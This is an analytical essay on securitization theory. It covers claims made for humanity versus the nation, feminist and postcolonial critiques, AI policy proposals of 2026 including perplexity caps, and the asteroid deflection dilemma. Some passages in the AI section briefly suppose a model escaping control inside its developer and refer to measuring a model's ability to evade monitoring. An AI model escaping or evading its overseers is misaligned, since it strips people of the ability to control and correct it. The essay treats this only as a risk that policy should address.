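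The ozone layer is also a difficult case for Uchaev and Kvartalnov. In 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy it, under the same state system and with the same assumptions about the future. One possible reply is that the ozone treaty asked no state to give up much sovereignty, but cost is a simpler explanation. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes, while fossil fuels ran most of the world's economy. Cost may account for much of the difference between the two treaties, but neither Sears's theory nor the argument about time gives it a central place.

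Governments can also support a measure without accepting that humanity's survival is at stake. China officially favours abolishing nuclear weapons, but Vuori searched its leaders' statements, military doctrine and diplomacy and did not find the argument that these weapons physically threaten humanity or civilization. China has also treated climate change more as an issue for international negotiation than as a national security threat. If great powers can cooperate on such terms, they may still act when macrosecuritization fails.

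### Who speaks as humanity

Sears wanted claims on behalf of humanity to succeed more often. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that this would be safe. They credit Sears with bringing an explicit theory of security into the study of existential risk, where researchers had mostly assumed that security was good and needed no explanation. But they regard his framework as itself a securitizing move that helps create the "humanity" it proposes to defend.

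Their first worry is that the word "humanity" hides inequality. People contribute very unequally to global dangers and are unequally exposed to them. Colonizers who claimed to act for civilization often placed other peoples outside it, classing them with nature as "savages". A policy that treats everyone as a single vulnerable species can obscure both this inequality and this history.

Sears answered part of this with what he called survival interdependence. If a war or a pandemic could kill everyone, people share an interest in preventing it, however unequal they are. This argument is strong for extinction but weaker for climate change, where the rich can buy protection that the poor cannot. It also barely addresses the remedies. Even when a threat would kill everyone, a ban on a technology or an inspection regime can burden some countries far more than others.

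Hobson and Corry also question whether the language of security can be separated from its national origins. Sears held that its logic stays the same whatever it protects. Hobson and Corry reply that the language developed around sovereign states, secrecy and emergency powers, and that officials may carry those habits to a planetary scale, where they seem to require something like a world state. As an example of where this could lead, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which in their reading ends in global surveillance and pre-emptive policing. They add that Sears's framework blurs the line between a direct threat and a distant risk, which would extend emergency thinking further.

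Sears's preferred methods point away from the coercion that Hobson and Corry fear, since mutual restraint requires states to give up dangerous capabilities and gives nobody a licence to attack. But restraint is hard to enforce. If one state refuses to hold back, the others must either accept the danger or use coercion. They would have the same choice if humanity were left out of the argument, and on Sears's evidence the national narrative would then face less competition.

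Hobson and Corry's last objection is that whoever defines humanity and chooses how to protect it acts as a sovereign. They fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a global security elite working through the existing hierarchy of states. Sears's own finding that a handful of great powers determine which claims succeed makes this fear more plausible. He had begun to worry about it himself by September 2020, when he asked in a message that Belfield quotes who defines humanity "and for what ends", and called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference". He wrote that different communities might fear different threats and want different responses, so setting global priorities would require a truly global discussion. His theory of success doesn't require one, since three governments could agree on what threatens humanity without consulting anyone else.

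## AI as a threat to the nation or to humanity

Artificial intelligence is the most recent of the three cases that Sears studied closely, and speakers still disagree over which of his two narratives fits it. Some present it as a danger to everyone, and others as a source of power that a rival state must not get first. People who agree about how capable AI will become can therefore want opposite policies.

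### "Situational Awareness" and its critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who later founded an AI investment firm, presented AI as a matter of national survival in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead". He expected superintelligence within a few years and wanted the US government to build it before China could, in a secure national programme he called "the Project". He argued for speed partly on safety grounds, because a lead of one or two years, unlike a lead of one or two months, would let a country spend six months making its systems safe at the most dangerous stage.

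Critics drawing on Sears's dissertation objected to the essay's referent object. The essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. These counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasizes, but they aren't evidence for or against his claims about China.

The critics' more serious charge is that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the race it describes. If officials in Washington come to believe that superintelligence will decide which country survives, they will fund a crash programme, and officials in Beijing who learn of it will have good reason to start their own. Aschenbrenner himself expects the work to become so expensive that it will need government backing. If he is right, the programme may never begin unless someone first persuades the government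 that the nation's survival depends on it.

The critics also doubt that a country could use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. US leaders would have to convince officials and voters that falling behind means ruin to gain the lead, and then convince the same people that a six-month delay is safe to use it. History gives this doubt some support, since American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb effort had failed. The race could also lead to war. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent, which would give a rival a reason to attack before anyone finished building it. The critics infer that both sides might prefer an agreement not to build it, and that such an agreement would be easier to reach than the atomic one proposed in 1946, since neither side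 would have to give up a weapon it already had.

Some readers granted that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause too quickly but still thought his strategy was the better bet. They argued that China may refuse to cooperate whatever Americans say, in which case restraint by one side would only change which country builds advanced AI first. They also argued that national security officials can influence politicians who care little about AI safety, so the claim that AI threatens the nation may be the only one that moves a government to act.

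An official body soon adopted the national claim. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. There is no evidence that the essay caused this. The recommendation supports the view that national security arguments persuade officials, but it also supports the critics, because the commission wanted faster development.

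### Who wanted what in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The law would also slow the most advanced work and prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human direction. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In his earlier essay, he asked the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on the country.

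In an essay on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

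On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

The US administration resists mandatory limits. Its action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, made American dominance in AI a matter of national security, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law would have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation. But the administration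 has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits AI companies to develop safety standards.

| Speaker | Referent object | Threat | Measure demanded | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Humanity, and democratic states | AI that escapes control or helps attackers; authoritarian states that build it first | A law that requires outside checks and slows the most advanced work | Congress |
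| Altman and Brockman | Human control over AI | AI whose abilities outgrow the safeguards | Successive limits that companies agree among themselves | Rival AI companies |
| Burnham | Human control over AI, in every country | AI that improves itself without human direction | An international compact | G20 governments |
| US administration | The United States and its lead in AI | Rival states, and rules that slow American companies | Light regulation and voluntary standards | Congress and American industry |

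The three speakers who want to protect humanity or human control ask for restraint, and the one that puts the nation first asks for speed. Amodei wants to protect both humanity and the nation, and he favors a slower race that democracies still win. Sanders, who spoke only for humanity, wanted a ban on superintelligence. But the referent object does not fully explain why the two differ, because Amodei also believes that companies can build powerful AI safely and says he would stop if he came to think otherwise.

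Each speaker also needs to persuade a different audience, and none has clearly succeeded. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside his own company. Altman and Brockman do not need to persuade a legislature, but a promise among competitors binds only those who make it, and only while they choose to keep it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the referent object matters less than what the speaker names as the threat. A government that wants only to protect its own citizens from AI-designed biological weapons might order companies to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make everyone else safer too. Rivalry could also have unintended benefits. If the United States made companies guard their models to stop China from copying them, terrorists would also find them harder to steal. On this view,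 national securitization could prepare the way for macrosecuritization, since a state can act at home before others agree to act together. However, a state that mainly fears its rival has reason to build the technology faster and put it to military use.

### Treating AI as an ordinary risk

Both sides of the argument over Aschenbrenner accept that AI is an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather move it out of emergency politics. They analysed 25 documents and statements from US government bodies, scientific organizations and the press, and sorted them by whether they spoke of threats or of risks. Speakers who describe a direct and present threat name an enemy and ask for exceptional powers. Those who describe a risk look for conditions that could eventually lead to harm, and ask for monitoring and safety margins. Political scientist Olaf Corry called this second approach riskification.

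The US government uses both languages. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20.3% of the coded passages and militarization for 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the figures were 3.3% and 10.7%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a body's mandate shapes what it sees, so a national security commission tends to find adversaries. But the two documents also come from different presidencies, and the study's 25 texts are too few to separate the institution's influence from that of the party in power.

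Those who warn of a threat to humanity do not always call for emergency measures. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, also warned of a catastrophe for humanity but proposed research and international regulation that need no exceptional powers.

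Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour this second approach because it takes the danger seriously without a permanent state of alarm, and because countries can more easily cooperate on shared risks than on enemies. Many proposed rules can also be adopted without declaring an emergency. Biden's order made developers report on how they trained and tested models above a certain size, much as drug companies and aircraft makers report to their regulators. By contrast, a system in which a government registers and controls every AI model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that risk management can also make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to police themselves.

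Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan recommend a similar policy for different reasons in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organizations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that the pace of adaptation will determine when AI's effects arrive. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

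Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Amodei largely about whether the worst dangers depend on adoption. A hospital may need years to reorganize around an AI system, which gives regulators time. But a model that escapes control inside the company that trained it could be dangerous before any other organization adopts it. Someone who thinks such an escape is likely will find ordinary regulation too slow, even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the economy.

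### Perplexity as a measure of danger

Any agreement to limit AI needs a rule for recognizing when a company has reached the limit. Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Altman and Brockman's plan relies on it. Companies build a model in two main stages, and perplexity measures only the first. In that stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, which teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks.

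To compute a pretrained model's perplexity, researchers give the model text it has never seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower values of both mean better predictions. OpenAI measures this on its own private code. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, or a typical probability of 37% for the right token. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to commit to a limit and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor what their models do.

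Recent progress makes the proposal more urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three objections to using it as a limit. Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, companies can change the number by changing how they train or test, and a cap would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". For the first objection, Kaplan compares loss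 with Anthropic's own capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces the figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's own graph supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studies models that anyone can download and estimates that, among those with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight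 frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at best, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. An outside body could solve this by testing every model on the same text and averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens.

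The other faults are harder to repair. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates gaming with the absurd example of a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and pass any test. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the cap held, then use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap, because even an imperfect one would buy time and could be improved. But they want a reasonable third party to enforce it, and Pachocki does not name one.

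Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these capture more than perplexity does, but they also depend more on the judgement of whoever designs and weighs them, and Anthropic built the index that makes perplexity look inadequate.

Which models fall under a limit depends on the measure used. GPT-4.5 ranks ahead of o3 by perplexity, so a cap based on perplexity would stop it first, but o3 is well ahead by Anthropic's index. Two regulators who both wanted to protect humanity from powerful AI could therefore designate different systems as the threat. A government that feared China most would instead measure the American lead, and on that basis could see a cap on American models as a threat to the nation.

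## Whose warnings are heard

Sanders, Amodei and Burnham struggled to persuade their audiences, but each could speak without fear and expect the press to report what they said, which many people in danger cannot do. Securitization theory begins with a claim that someone makes and an audience accepts, so it is of little use for studying dangers that nobody dares to mention, or that people mention without effect.

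The theory's defenders can reply that it only describes how politics works, and that powerful people do win most arguments about security. Its critics largely accept that description, but object that researchers who look only for public claims will miss people whom a political system has already silenced, and may mistake their findings for a full account of who is threatened.

### Dangers that nobody can safely name

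Lene Hansen's *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000) is a much-cited feminist critique of the Copenhagen School. Its title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story, in which the little mermaid gives up her voice to become human and so cannot tell the prince who she is. The paper's main case is honour killing in Pakistan, in which relatives kill a woman because they believe something she did, or a rape she suffered, has shamed the family.

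Hansen called the first problem "security as silence". A threatened woman may be unable to raise the alarm, or may put herself in more danger by doing so. Under Pakistani law at the time, a woman who reported a rape and could not prove it risked prosecution for sex outside marriage. Seeking legal help could be dangerous too. In April 1999 Samia Sarwar, who wanted a divorce, agreed to see her mother at her lawyer's office in Lahore, and a man who arrived with the mother shot Sarwar dead. In such cases the threat itself causes some of the silence, but an analyst applying the theory would see only that nobody had made a securitizing move.

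The second problem, "subsuming security", concerns the referent object, or the threatened party. The Copenhagen School expects this to be a group with its own identity, such as a nation or a religious community, that somebody can speak for. Women seldom form a separate group, because each also belongs to a family, a nation and often a religion. Violence against them therefore tends to count as an attack on one of those other groups, or as a series of private crimes. Baker (2021), in *The contingencies of whiteness*, recalls that in Hansen's wider research on the Bosnian war, rape could become a collective security problem in wartime but not in peacetime. A Pakistani woman who needs protection from her own relatives fits the scheme even less well, since her community is supposed to be the threatened party.

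Xavier Guillaume argues in *How to do things with silence* that an analyst who looks for the meaning behind a silence may find only what they expected. Some people keep quiet because they are afraid, others because they are content or refuse to deal with the authorities. Court records, hospital admissions and interviews in a safe place can help to tell these reasons apart, but each takes far more work than reading a minister's speech.

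People can also raise an alarm without making a speech. In *The Copenhagen School on Tour in Kyrgyzstan*, Wilkinson (2007) tested the theory on the events of March 2005. Protesters angry about parliamentary elections occupied government buildings in southern Kyrgyzstan, a crowd stormed the presidential offices in the capital, and President Askar Akayev fled. Wilkinson argues that the theory focuses on speech at the expense of physical action, and so produces a simplified and Westernized account of what happened.

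Wilkinson's other complaint is that the theory assumes European ideas of society and the state hold everywhere. Wilkinson calls this a "Westphalian straitjacket", after the 1648 peace treaties that scholars conventionally treat as the origin of the sovereign state. Where people rely on kin and local patrons more than on ministries, it may be unclear who speaks for "society" or which audience has to agree. Wilkinson concludes that the theory in its current form does not suit empirical studies outside the West, and that scholars would have to address both problems before applying it universally.

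### Spoken, heard and still ineffective

Bertrand (2018) argues in *Can the subaltern securitize?* that silence is only one of three ways a claim can be lost. The title adapts that of Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak's 1988 essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?", and Bertrand uses "subaltern" broadly, for people a political order has pushed to its margins. To distinguish the three ways, Bertrand draws on the philosophers Jennifer Hornsby and Rae Langton, who used Austin's layers of speech to explain how people can be silenced.

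In *locutionary silencing*, people never say the words. Hansen's case is one example. Bertrand takes another from Nicole Jackson's research on Central Asia, where women had almost no public voice and could not or would not push sex trafficking up a security agenda dominated by terrorism and drug smuggling.

In *illocutionary frustration*, the audience understands the speaker but does not agree. For Austin, a warning succeeds once someone hears it and recognizes it as a warning. A securitizing move also needs acceptance, so an audience can defeat it just by withholding agreement. After Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply in 2014, residents complained of foul water and rashes. The water contained lead, but officials told residents for more than a year that it was safe.

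In *illocutionary disablement*, which is harder to see, the audience hears the words but does not recognize the act the speaker intends, as when an actor on stage notices a real fire and shouts a warning that the audience takes for part of the play. Beliefs about the speaker can have the same effect. If the police already suspect a man of extremism and he says that surveillance endangers his community, they may hear hostility to the state and treat his warning as more evidence against him, in which case giving him more chances to speak would not help.

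Bertrand's second argument is that the subaltern cannot securitize because others already speak for them. Bertrand illustrates this with New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, when groups of men robbed and sexually assaulted women near the main station. Police had received 1,054 criminal complaints by February. Politicians and commentators cited the women's safety as a reason to restrict refugees, presenting women mainly as people in need of defense and refugees mainly as a threat. Such protection may even harm the people it is meant to protect. Baker describes how in 2002 Denmark, citing concern about forced marriage among immigrants, barred people under 24 from bringing in a foreign spouse. Hundreds of couples settled in Sweden instead.

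Scholars who write about silenced people can make the same mistake, and Bertrand's criticism extends to well-meaning critics of the theory. Spivak's essay distinguishes two meanings of "represent": to stand in for people, as a delegate does, and to depict them, as a portrait does. Constituents can dismiss a delegate who misrepresents them, but people depicted in an academic article usually have no such remedy and may never read it.

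Finally, Bertrand objects to the theory's reputation as a "critical" approach to security. Textbooks classify it this way, which suggests that it exposes unequal power. Bertrand thinks this label helps to hide and excuse the exclusion.

The strength of Bertrand's thesis depends on what "subaltern" means. Spivak used the word for a position from which a person cannot be heard at all, so anyone who gained a hearing would not be subaltern and could not be a counterexample. Bertrand defines it more broadly, so evidence can count against the thesis. If marginalized people sometimes persuaded others to treat a danger as a matter of survival, the thesis would be wrong, or at least too strong.

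### The dispute over racism

Howell and Richter-Montpetit (2019), in *Is securitization theory racist?*, went much further and alleged a "foundational role of racist thought in securitization theory". On their reading, the Copenhagen School imagines normal politics as reasoned, civilized dialogue and securitization as a possible fall back into a "state of nature", an idea with a long racial history. They argued that the school presents Europe as having advanced furthest towards normal politics and Africa as the place where anarchy persists. This picture of Europe, they argued, leaves out Europe's colonial violence and the violence of liberal politics at home. They concluded that the theory puts order before justice, and they doubted that anyone could rescue it or even the word "securitization".

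Wæver and Buzan answered in 2020 with a short article, *Racism and responsibility*, and a 98-page companion, *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*. Their most damaging point is that two of the critique's three longest quotations come from a passage in the 1998 book that sets out a traditionalist position the book goes on to reject. The critique attributes the third to Wæver, but it is by the philosopher of language Marina Sbisà, and he had used it as an epigraph. They also reply that most of their citations of Samuel Huntington on a "clash of civilizations" treat his writing as an example of securitization, not as an authority. They compare the critics' method to a deepfake that reassembles fragments of recordings into a statement nobody made.

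Wæver and Buzan conceded only that a passage on the residents of megacities should have said "political identity" instead of "identity". They called the charge of racism libellous and thought the journal should retract Howell and Richter-Montpetit's article. Howell and Richter-Montpetit had said that they were describing systemic racism, not the prejudice of individuals. This did not reassure Wæver and Buzan, because the evidence came from their own texts.

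The critique had also accused Hansen of reaffirming racist thought by presenting Pakistani and Bosnian women as silent victims while overlooking women's insecurity in places like Denmark. Hansen rejected this in *Are 'core' feminist critiques of securitization theory racist?* (2020). According to Baker, the two sides disagree about whether Hansen's writing silenced these women or described how violent people and national politics had silenced them. Hansen added that her work on Bosnia was relevant to Denmark because it showed that peacetime rape did not count as a collective security problem there either.

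The argument soon spread beyond the journal. In *It isn't just about Wæver and Buzan* (2020), published by Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Jarrod Hayes agreed that scholars should examine the theory for racial assumptions but thought the critique did not support its conclusion. He worried about doctoral students and scholars outside Europe and North America, some of whom use the theory to study racism. Richter-Montpetit's department at the University of Sussex objected to attacks on the two critics' integrity and to pressure on journals to retract articles about race and colonialism.

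The misattributed quotations seriously weaken the case that racist thought is the theory's foundation, because they appear where the critique most needs direct evidence. They do not resolve the worry about "normal politics". For a Black citizen of Mississippi in 1955, normal politics meant being kept from voting, and a return to it offered no chance to debate anything. The theory's preference for ordinary procedure assumes that people can use that procedure. Wæver and Buzan partly answer this by distinguishing what a theory has not done from what it cannot do. A researcher can use the theory to ask how white politicians securitized Black voters, and Wæver and Buzan list studies of racism that already use it.

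Later contributors tried to move past the question of guilt. Wæver and Buzan had offered post-Cold War Bosnia as a counterexample, a white society that they had linked with anarchy. Baker argues that Bosnians' acceptance as white was itself uncertain, although it was secure enough for European countries to admit them more readily than African refugees. The example therefore supports their defence less than it seems to. Gomes and Marques, in *Can securitization theory be saved from itself?* (2021), would keep the theory and widen it with decolonial and feminist ideas, so that it covers marginalized voices and is not confined to states. Coleman, in *Racism! What do you mean?* (2021), thinks that adding such voices is not enough. Coleman argues that scholars who begin with security will notice threats and enemies but overlook the ordinary economic workings that cause poor and non-white people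 to be abandoned.

### Island states at the Security Council

The governments of small island states are better placed to be heard than the women in Hansen's article, since each has a seat at the United Nations. In April 2007 Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on climate change, which ended without a decision. Papua New Guinea's ambassador, speaking for Pacific island states, compared the danger to that of guns and bombs and asked the Council to keep the issue under review. China replied that climate change was essentially a question of sustainable development and that the Council lacked the expertise to handle it.

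China's reply resembles illocutionary disablement, because China classified the warning as a kind of issue on which the Council has nothing to do, without denying that the seas were rising. But the motives for objecting to the debate were mixed. Pakistan also objected, on behalf of a large group of developing countries that did not want a body dominated by five permanent members to gain power over their economies. That is a reasonable fear about securitization, and the countries that raised it are often unheard themselves.

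The islands tried again in 2011, when Nauru's president, Marcus Stephen, asked the UN Security Council for a special representative on climate and security and for an assessment of whether the UN could cope with the consequences. The Council issued a statement that climate change might in the long run aggravate existing threats to peace, but did not appoint the representative. In 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to build climate risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, India voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

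The islands made more progress through the International Court of Justice. Law students from the Pacific started a campaign to bring climate change before the court, and Vanuatu took it to the General Assembly, which requested an opinion by consensus in 2023. In July 2025 the court advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate and that states that breach them may have to make reparation. The opinion is not directly binding, but courts and negotiators can use it.

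Islanders have also had to contend with sympathetic outsiders, whose news reports often depict them as doomed or as future refugees. The Pacific Climate Warriors, a youth movement, answered with the slogan "We are not drowning. We are fighting." Someone who believes the islands are doomed will plan for evacuation, whereas the islands' own governments have mostly asked for lower emissions and money to adapt.

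### Survivors of nuclear tests

In February 1946 an American commodore asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, to leave their atoll so that the United States could test atomic bombs there, "for the good of mankind". They expected to return. By 1958 the United States had carried out 67 tests in the Marshall Islands, and Bikini still has no permanent population. Hobson and Corry's warning that "humanity" can hide inequality fits this case closely, since the islanders gave up their home for mankind without having any say in what mankind needed.

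After a hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 spread fallout over inhabited atolls, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN Trusteeship Council, which supervised the American administration of the Marshall Islands. They asked for the tests to stop or, if that was impossible, for better precautions and for payment to those who had lost land. The Council recommended precautions and compensation but did not call for a halt, and dozens more tests followed. Everyone involved understood the petition, but it failed because the government that could stop the tests was the one conducting them.

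Survivors got a different response from the movement for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, and at the UN negotiations in 2017, diplomats heard from people who had survived the bombings of Japan or lived near test sites. Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian whose father lost his sight after a British test, presented a statement from Indigenous groups asking the negotiators to recognize the disproportionate harm to Indigenous peoples and to provide for victims and contaminated land. The treaty's preamble acknowledges that harm, and Article 6 requires states to help victims and clean up affected areas.

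But the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join the treaty. This also weakened what the survivors had won, because the duty to help victims falls first on the state where they live, and countries that carried out tests owe assistance under the treaty only if they join it. The Marshall Islands voted for the text in 2017 but then held back from signing, partly out of concern that it would relieve the United States of responsibility.

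Both cases count against the strongest form of Bertrand's thesis, since marginalized speakers changed a treaty and obtained a court opinion. But they did so mainly by speaking of harm and legal duty, and neither success forced the most powerful states to act. Bertrand could fairly reply that the cases are not counterexamples, because the islanders and survivors still had not secured extraordinary measures from anyone able to take them.

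### What a shield's designers would have to change

Telescopes can find asteroids without anyone speaking up, so for an asteroid shield the critique applies less to detection than to who decides how to respond, including whether the countries under an asteroid's possible path have a say. A shield against dangerous AI would depend much more on testimony. An engineer who sees something alarming may fear losing a job or a visa, and people harmed by a system in a poor country may not know that anyone is collecting reports. If the critics are right, the shield's designers could not treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety. They would have to protect people who report anonymously and pay investigators to seek out those who have not come forward.

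They would also have to change how warnings are sorted. The Security Council could set the islands' claim aside by assigning it to another forum. A shield's operators should therefore record a warning in the speaker's own terms before classifying it, and stay responsible for it until some institution has given a reasoned answer. Disablement is especially likely after a designation. If operators have classed a laboratory as dangerous, its staff will say the work is harmless whether or not it is. The threat definition would need to state in advance what evidence could clear them, or nothing they said would count.

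People burdened by a shield, including those who live near its test ranges and launch sites, would need representatives they can choose and dismiss. Designers should seek these residents' consent while they can still choose another site. A formal right to challenge decisions would mainly help people who know that a decision affects them and can safely object.

Listening to more people would bring in more mistaken and malicious warnings, and a government could flood the system with false warnings to hide a real one. Designers could limit the damage by setting a low threshold for investigating a claim and a much higher one for using force. None of this would satisfy Coleman, because a shield's operators would still be looking for threats, however well they listened, and people dying of poverty or neglect would have to describe their condition as a threat before the operators would consider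 it.

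## The asteroid deflection dilemma

A shield can be dangerous even if its operators listen to everyone, because equipment that stops a threat may also be able to cause it. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, a problem known as the deflection dilemma. Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox discussed asteroids as weapons in a 1964 book, and the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro later turned the worry into an argument against building a shield.

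Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, accepted that the danger was real. They estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. But they put the odds of finding one on course to hit the Earth in the 21st century at about 1 in 5,000, and expected a telescope survey to give decades or even centuries of warning. People could therefore wait until astronomers found a threatening object before paying for a way to stop it, with almost no loss of safety.

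Building a deflection system early would add a new danger, because the same method could steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth. The most discussed proposal was to set off a series of nuclear explosions beside an asteroid, each nudging it slightly, since one large blast might break it apart. Sagan, Ostro and two colleagues calculated that about 60 megatons, not much more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, could make an asteroid called 1991 OA hit the Earth in 2070. Sagan and Ostro knew of no other way for a few nuclear weapons to destroy global civilization. They doubted that any safeguard could reliably keep such a system from a future Hitler, a religious fanatic or a careless technician.

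### Counting the chances for misuse

Alan Harris of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory wrote a chapter called "The Deflection Dilemma" with Sagan and Ostro. They estimated that a system able to change an asteroid's speed by about one metre per second would offer about 100 chances for misuse for each time anyone needed it for defence.

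A system that can shift an asteroid by ten times the Earth's radius can steer into the Earth almost any asteroid that would otherwise pass within ten radii of the Earth's centre. A circle of that radius has 100 times the area of the Earth's disc, so about 100 asteroids pass through it for each one that hits. Changing an asteroid's velocity by one metre per second a year ahead moves it by roughly 5 to 15 Earth radii, depending on the direction of the push.

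An attacker with more time has many more chances. Sagan and Ostro wrote that, of the roughly 100 large asteroids then known, about one a century would come close enough for someone to deflect it into the Earth. They estimated that about 2,000 existed, so a complete catalogue would offer about 20 a century. With one natural impact every 5,000 centuries, there would be 100,000 chances for misuse for each defensive use. A push of one metre per second could produce a ratio that high if it were given 20 years ahead, because the asteroid could then drift by as much as 300 Earth radii. However, other countries would also have those 20 years to notice the plot.

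Both ratios count opportunities for misuse, most of which would pass without anyone trying to exploit them. With 100 opportunities for each defensive use, misuse outweighs the benefit only if people successfully exploit more than one in 100. At the higher ratio, the threshold is one in 100,000.

### The break-even sum

An impact risk of 1 in 5,000 per century is about 2 in a million per year, which is the most risk a perfect shield could remove. If the shield's existence adds a yearly chance of equally bad misuse above 2 in a million, people are in more danger with it than without it. For a shield that would stop only half of all impacts, the threshold is 1 in a million. If misuse would kill a tenth as many people as a natural impact, these thresholds are ten times higher.

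Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* describes a version of the argument in which Sagan put the odds of needing the technology at 1 in 10,000 over 50 years, which is the same yearly rate of 1 in 500,000. Sagan thought misuse was almost certainly more likely. Anyone who disagrees has to believe that such a system would go more than 500,000 years, on average, without a catastrophic misuse, which is longer than our species has existed. But nobody can measure to within a few parts in a million the chance of misusing a system that has never existed, and Sagan and Ostro called that chance unknown.

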